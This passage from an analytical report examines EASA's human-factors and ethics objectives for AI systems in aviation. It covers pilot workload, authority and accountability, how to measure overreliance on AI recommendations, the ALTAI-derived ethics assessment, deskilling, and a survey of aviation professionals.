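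EASA also suggests using voice stress as a sign that time is short and that someone may be deciding too quickly. It cites no evidence for this under HF-07. The system has better data for judging whether time is short, such as the phase of flight. Voice stress is a weak sign of a hasty decision, because people also sound stressed when they are handling an emergency well. If a stressed voice were twice as common in poor decisions as in sound ones, hearing it would raise the probability of a poor decision from one in 200 to about one in 100. A pilot who hasn't noticed the problem most needs an alert, but may sound calm.

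### Whether the help adds work

Every proposal, explanation and cross-check takes some of the user's attention. An airliner on a normal approach at 140 knots descends the last 1,000 feet in about 80 seconds. A spoken proposal of 20 words lasts about eight seconds, and the pilot may need seven more to consider it and reply. Three such exchanges would take 45 of the 80 seconds.

EASA's main remedy is to change the channel, for example by displaying a message instead of speaking it when the pilot is listening to the radio. This stops messages from masking each other, but the pilot still has to read the message and decide. A better remedy would be for the pilot and the system to agree before the descent on what the system will do if the autopilot fails, so that it needs only a word of confirmation later. But a division of tasks agreed in advance defines cooperation (2A), so at the busiest moments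 a well-designed 2B system might have to work much like a 2A system.

Experiments are needed to show whether such systems reduce workload overall. HAIKU, the EU project behind *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, built prototypes for simulations with licensed pilots and controllers. One directs a startled pilot to the instruments that matter during the roughly 20 seconds when a sudden event can disrupt thinking. Another negotiates a new destination with the crew, and a third does repetitive tasks for a controller in a remote tower, who can veto its actions. The paper applies 165 requirements to the three designs and concludes that the set suits different levels of maturity and autonomy and that design teams accept it. These findings don't establish whether the prototypes reduce workload, because a requirement that design teams accept could still leave the controller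 busier.

Pilots' reactions to a second project were less encouraging. SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), a review by the British and Spanish aviation authorities, covers a tool that warns Airbus A320 crews by text when an approach is likely to become unstable. Pilots in focus groups said they typically recognise unstable approaches and know how to correct them. The tool doesn't recommend a correction, so for these pilots it would mostly add to what they have to read. But the focus groups didn't measure pilots' performance, and the review notes that unstable approaches still contribute significantly to runway incidents, so some crews evidently miss them or continue anyway.

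For a controllers' assistant in the same project, the SafeTeam Consortium suggests the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. If each pilot in such a study flies with and without the system, and the difference in scores has a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, it takes a little over 30 pilots to have an 80% chance of detecting an average reduction of 10 points. Participants usually fill in the questionnaire after the exercise, so their ratings can miss a brief spike in workload during a mostly quiet session. A small trial also provides little evidence about rare breakdowns. If 20 crews all cope, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence.

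### How much authority the person keeps

The pilots' associations want AI to have a much smaller role than collaboration. de Vos (2026), in *AI Must Support, Not Replace*, reports on a joint position paper by the European Cockpit Association and IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations. They want AI to be a support tool, not an "executive agent", that offers options but never directives and that pilots can override at any time. They would allow eye tracking and physiological sensors only with strict safeguards and voluntary participation. Proxima would use both, along with cameras pointed at the pilot's face and measurements of heart and brain activity.

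Their central principle is that accountability and authority must go together. EASA's Level 2B is hard to reconcile with this, because the pilot remains accountable for the flight while handing part of the authority to the system. EASA can answer that the pilot oversees everything the system does and can override it. A captain is also already accountable for a flight on which a co-pilot makes some of the decisions. But a co-pilot holds a licence and shares the responsibility, and being able to override the system helps little if the pilot doesn't notice the problem in time.

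The associations have an interest here, since a virtual co-pilot could replace some of their members. Their argument still identifies what EASA has to show, and EASA has moved some way towards it. In September 2026 EASA told Asia-Pacific authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It said that the person needs a clear and workable role, with training, alerts, and ways to override and recover, and that authorities should ask whether that role is realistic in abnormal operations too. However, the two sides are moving apart on how much to automate. EASA's June 2026 draft explores operations in which the end user is remote or absent.

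### What existing rules let an authority check

Authorities already have a legal basis for examining much of this in cockpits. CS 25.1302, part of EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes, requires a flight deck whose design does not lead crews into error. As far as practicable, the equipment must also let crews acting in good faith manage the errors that designers can reasonably expect in service. Similar requirements apply to helicopters and new vertical take-off aircraft.

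Under this rule, an authority could ask whether the crew can see which tasks the system has, whether its behaviour is predictable, and whether a pilot can undo a mistaken "accept". The rule doesn't require a probability of human error, which EASA considers impossible to predict. A separate specification, CS 25.1523, requires the manufacturer to consider each crew member's workload when setting the minimum crew, so an authority can raise workload as an issue even though the HF objectives don't cover it.

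CS 25.1302 was written for conventional automation. It excludes errors of skill in manual flying, and EASA expects slips to matter more when pilots must constantly acknowledge and approve what a system does. It also doesn't specifically address negotiation or the reassignment of tasks in flight. EASA considers it a valid framework for Level 1 and a basis for Level 2, and anticipates no change to the certification rules for Level 2A. For Level 2B, EASA expects to need new guidance and possibly changes to the specifications.

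Air traffic management has no equivalent of the usability rules for cockpits. Regulation (EU) 2017/373, the main EU law for air navigation services, covers controllers' fatigue, stress and rosters, but according to EASA it has no human-factors requirements for the design of equipment. Providers of air traffic services must include people in the safety assessment of any change, though only from a safety perspective. An authority could object to a confusing display if it could show a hazard, but not simply by citing a usability rule. The SafeTeam Consortium reads the regulation more broadly than EASA and lists human-factors integration and usability among its subjects. In the meantime, EASA refers applicants to voluntary methods from EUROCONTROL and SESAR, the EU's air traffic research programme.

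The SafeTeam Consortium found that national authorities have no dedicated approval route for tools that only advise air traffic controllers by forecasting traffic complexity. The service provider would validate such a tool under its own safety management system, and liability for a decision would currently fall on the controller who made it. The tool under review showed no measure of its uncertainty and could not detect a gradual decline in the quality of its forecasts. EASA's planned second rule proposal, on individual areas of aviation, could supply the missing requirement for controllers' equipment.

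## Trust, overreliance and the ethics-based assessment

If a forecasting tool gives no measure of its uncertainty, a controller has to decide how far to trust it on other grounds, such as how well it performed last week. In Issue 02, EASA treats explanation as one of several influences on trust, and a good explanation doesn't have to increase trust. For example, if a system warns that it is malfunctioning, the user ought to trust it less.

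Designers should therefore aim for trust calibration, which means matching how far a person relies on a system to how reliable it is in the case at hand. EASA told Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026 that operators may over-trust or under-trust a system's output. Pilots share this concern. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the position paper of the two pilots' associations, lists calibrated trust among its regulatory priorities.

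### Measuring reliance

How often people accept a system's recommendations can be a badly misleading measure of whether they trust it appropriately. Suppose a system makes 200 recommendations, of which 180 are right, and a pilot accepts 171 of the right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The acceptance rate is 91.5%, which is close to the system's accuracy of 90% and looks like well-judged trust, but the pilot accepted 60% of the wrong recommendations. A second pilot who accepted 179 right recommendations and four wrong ones would have the same acceptance rate but a third as many errors.

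If rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as a success, the first pilot handled 179 recommendations correctly, one fewer than if they had accepted everything. But this count treats all mistakes alike. Rejecting nine sound recommendations might waste some fuel, while any of the eight errors the pilot caught could have been serious.

An applicant therefore has to measure separately how often pilots accept right and wrong recommendations. The rate for wrong ones is hard to measure because a good system makes few errors. With only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval around that 60% runs from about 36% to 81%. Evaluators can add errors in a simulator, but a pilot who sees an error in one of every ten recommendations will probably be more alert than one who sees an error every few years.

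### Whether explanations reduce overreliance

Earlier research found that people follow an AI's wrong advice about as often with an explanation as without one. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2023) report five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced it. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

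Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Some of their 199 participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Neither experiment used pilots, who have professional training and far more at stake.

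If the results carry over to the cockpit, a diversion assistant should give reasons that the crew can check in seconds, such as a crosswind figure they can compare with the weather report. During cruise, it could also let the crew choose an airport before showing its own choice, though that wouldn't work with smoke in the cabin. Pilots' preferences would be a poor guide to the best design, since pilots might find the most effective design the most annoying.

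In these experiments, following wrong advice counts as overreliance, whereas EASA's Issue 02 uses the word for reliance by an end user who can no longer oversee the system. By that definition, the pilot who accepted 12 wrong recommendations might not be overreliant, provided the pilot could have caught them by looking. This is a gap in the definition, because errors still get through when a capable pilot doesn't look for them.

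### From ALTAI to EASA's objectives

EASA's rule against overreliance is part of its ethics-based assessment, which draws on ALTAI, a questionnaire that organisations can use to assess their own AI systems. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published ALTAI in 2020. Its seven headings come from the group's 2019 ethics guidelines, which started from respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability. EASA, which calls the headings "gears", regarded ALTAI as a non-binding suggestion and adapted it to its legal remit and the needs of aviation.

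| ALTAI heading | What EASA does with it | Ethics objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Covers most questions through its other objectives | ET-02 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Covers all questions through its other objectives | None |
| Privacy and data governance | Leaves personal data to data protection law | ET-03 |
| Transparency | Covers all questions through its other objectives | None |
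| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Asks applicants to check first whether the system has any impact | ET-04 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sets new objectives and leaves wider effects on work and society to other authorities | ET-05 to ET-08 |
| Accountability | Covers auditability and risk management elsewhere and treats the rest as outside its remit | None |

Much of this is sensible, since an applicant who has already produced evidence of robustness would gain nothing by answering the same questions again under an ethical heading. The questions EASA leaves to other authorities are less certain to be addressed. EASA has sketched which items those authorities might oversee, but its paper is non-binding and can't oblige them to do so.

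Under ET-01, every applicant with a machine-learning system should perform the ethics-based assessment. EASA only suggests using ALTAI's seven headings for it, together with EASA's own clarifications and the other seven objectives.

### "No risk" of overreliance

Under ET-02, the applicant should ensure that the system "bears no risk" of creating overreliance or attachment, stimulating addictive behaviour, or manipulating the end user. EASA distinguishes attachment, an emotional bond, from overreliance, which concerns trust and dependence on support. It considers any system that could have these effects unacceptable in aviation. As a means of compliance, it proposes that the applicant's tests include checking that end users can perform oversight.

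No test can show that there is no risk. Suppose a system gives wrong advice in 60 independent trials and the pilot catches it every time. The 95% upper bound on the rate of missed errors is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 trials without a miss. Three trials with each of 20 pilots would not count as 60 independent trials, because a pilot who checks carefully once is likely to do so again.

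The trials would also involve pilots who are new to the system and may expect it to fail. Suppose that in service the system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and a pilot sees 300 a year. The pilot would see an error about once every three years, and would confirm hundreds of correct recommendations in between. If people weigh effort against reward, as they did in the maze experiments, the pilot has less and less reason to check. After years of routine use, the trials would be weak evidence that pilots still oversee the system, even if they were good evidence that pilots once could.

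An airline could repeat the test during its pilots' regular simulator sessions by planting one wrong recommendation without warning. If 300 experienced pilots all caught it, the bound would fall to about 1%. More likely, some would miss it, and the authority would then need a maximum acceptable miss rate, which "no risk" doesn't provide. Such repeat tests would fit well under EASA's provisions for organisations (ORG-04), which call for continuous assessment of the ethical aspects.

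### Data, bias, disclosure and the environment

ET-03 adds little to existing law. Under it, applicants should comply with EU and national data protection rules and confirm that they have done so, for example with a data protection impact assessment. The European Cockpit Association wants more. It told Halldale that companies should use pilots' data only with the pilots' specific collective consent, and that the data needs protection from commercial exploitation and punitive use.

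Under ET-04, the applicant should avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias against individuals or groups "as far as" it could harm performance and safety. EASA deals with statistical bias in training data separately, under learning assurance. A speech recogniser that often mishears pilots with a particular accent clearly falls under ET-04 because it is both unfair and unsafe. A rostering system that keeps giving the same people the worst shifts may be just as unfair, but it falls outside the objective unless the applicant can see an effect on safety.

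EASA's proposed means of compliance for ET-04 is to raise awareness among developers through policies, procedures or guidance. This is easy to document but is weak evidence that the finished system is fair. Comparing error rates would be better evidence. If a recogniser mishears 2% of calls in one accent and 4% in another, testing about 1,100 independent calls in each accent gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

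ET-05 is probably the easiest of the eight to meet. The applicant should make sure end users know that they are dealing with an AI-based system and whether it records personal data about them. A statement in the user manual is enough.

The environmental analysis in ET-06 covers the system from development to disposal. The applicant should compare the system's energy use and carbon emissions with those of a system without AI, and consider aircraft noise, fuel consumption and human health. EASA acknowledges that no internationally agreed method exists for assessing the environmental impact of software, and points to criteria from the German Environment Agency, such as energy efficiency and how long the hardware remains usable.

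The applicant should also consider rebound effects. If an AI route planner saves 1% of the fuel on each flight, a rise in traffic of just over 1% cancels the saving. The applicant can measure the fuel its own system saves, but traffic also depends on ticket prices, airport capacity and how airlines use the money they save on fuel.

### New skills and lost skills

Under ET-07, the applicant should identify the new skills people need by comparing how they worked before with how they work alongside the system. Training then covers theory and practice, followed by mentoring on the job. ET-08 covers the loss of skills that people no longer use. The applicant should assess this risk and provide ways to retain those skills, such as practice in a controlled environment. The measures should be stricter for collaboration (2B) than for cooperation (2A).

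Loss of skills matters for overreliance too, because overseeing a task usually requires some ability to do it. A controller who hasn't separated traffic by hand for years may not recognize a poor proposed clearance, let alone be able to take over. According to Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response*, training managers fear a "cognitive erosion" in which people lose the ability to think critically on their own.

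EASA proposes evaluating skills at the end of the training programme. Skills are likely to be at their best then, so an applicant would learn more by testing them again after six months or a year of normal work. The applicant would also need the airline's help, because a manufacturer can recommend manual practice but doesn't control the rosters. Every hour of manual practice also reduces the efficiency for which the airline bought the system.

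### The limits of self-assessment

ALTAI is meant for organisations assessing their own work. These organisations usually want to deploy the system, and they can plausibly answer yes to many of the questions without giving evidence. EASA's version is stricter because it adds objectives and means of compliance, and the results go into an application that an authority will examine. But on fairness and on work and skills, the applicant first decides whether the system has any impact. If it finds none, it records that and has to address only the specific ET objectives. The applicant therefore has a large say in the scope of the assessment, even though it also has the most to gain from a short one.

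The choice of topics seems to be less of a problem. Bayerl et al. (2026), in *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition*, found that practitioners' concerns matched ALTAI's framework well, but that the emphasis varied with the setting. Some groups gave more weight to matters such as deskilling, safety or auditability. This supports EASA's decision to adapt the list to aviation, though it doesn't show that EASA adapted it well.

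Aviation already has a more demanding format, the assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system will be acceptably safe in its intended context. Safety engineers typically write it, and third parties often use it when deciding whether to approve the system. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) proposes using the same method for ethics. To address loss of skills, for instance, an applicant might claim that controllers can still handle traffic manually after a year with the system. It would then have to support the claim with test results and explain why the tested controllers were representative. The applicant would still write the argument, but a reviewer could challenge a particular step, which is harder when the applicant has only ticked a box. The extra work would be hard to justify for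 a minor Level 1A aid.

### What aviation professionals think

EASA also surveyed 231 aviation professionals over three weeks ending in January 2024, as *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports. Respondents read eight hypothetical scenarios and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. Those who rated their acceptance 3 or lower then explained what would change their minds.

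The average across all three ratings was 4.4, a little above the midpoint of 4. Comfort averaged 4.58, acceptance 4.34 and trust 4.28. In its press release, EASA (2025) gave the acceptance score as 4.4, which is slightly too high. According to the release and the report's summary, two thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario, but the count in the report is 171 out of 231, or 74%.

Either figure suggests more hostility than there was, because each person had eight chances to reject something. If each person had a 15% chance of rejecting each scenario, independently of the others, 73% would reject at least one. In practice, a sceptic is likely to reject several, so the average rejection rate per scenario was probably higher than 15%.

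Respondents were least comfortable with the deskilling scenario, in which an AI system takes over their role in air traffic control. Its average comfort rating was 3.62. They were convinced that they would lose their skills without practice and be unable to recover the situation manually if the technology failed. Monitoring a pilot's physiological data had the next lowest rating, at 4.18, and allocating airlines to airport terminals had the highest, at 4.88. Depending on the scenario, between about 80% and 98% of respondents wanted regulation.

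The sample limits what anyone can conclude from these numbers. EASA distributed the survey through its own AI community and online channels, about 81% of respondents were men, and 76% worked directly with AI. Respondents may well know more about AI than most pilots and controllers, and perhaps like it more. The ratings also concern imagined systems, so they can't replace an assessment of a real one.

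Soudain, who reviewed the report, took the survey as support for a balanced regulatory framework. Respondents clearly asked for regulation, but average scores for comfort and trust can't show how to balance it against competitiveness. Soudain also called trust critical, but a higher trust score would be an improvement only if the systems were trustworthy.

Respondents disagreed with EASA's approach to accountability. Berlenga asked who should be accountable when a person teams with an AI system, and 39% named the organisation that deploys the system, while only 6% named the end user. EASA's framework leaves the end user accountable for the operation throughout Level 2. Berlenga writes that the topic needs further consideration in Issue 03.

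### What the draft rules keep

EASA used the survey in preparing its rules. NPA 2025-07, which is still a draft, keeps the ethics-based assessment. According to Halldale's report on the training managers, the draft also keeps the duty to tell end users that they are interacting with AI, and provides a checklist for finding potential bias. The managers had asked that schools get explicit consent before sharing a trainee's data, but Halldale found little in the draft about data sharing or privacy.

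*The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists some of the proposed requirements. The slides drop the qualification about performance and safety from the requirement on unfair bias, so it could cover the rostering system that ET-04 leaves out. For Level 2 systems, they keep the ban on any risk of attachment, addictive behaviour or manipulation, but do not mention overreliance.

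EASA may have moved overreliance to another part of the draft, since the AI Act requires it to address the problem somewhere. Article 14 of the Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on it. Keeping people aware of this tendency is much more achievable than eliminating the risk, although a pilot who knows about overreliance can still fail to check the system.

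Waller's slides include a requirement, not among ET-01 to ET-08, that a Level 2 system and its planned use should not have "socially unacceptable characteristics". An applicant would need to know whose opinion counts and where the threshold lies. Physiological monitoring, which scored 4.18 out of 7, could fall on either side of that threshold.
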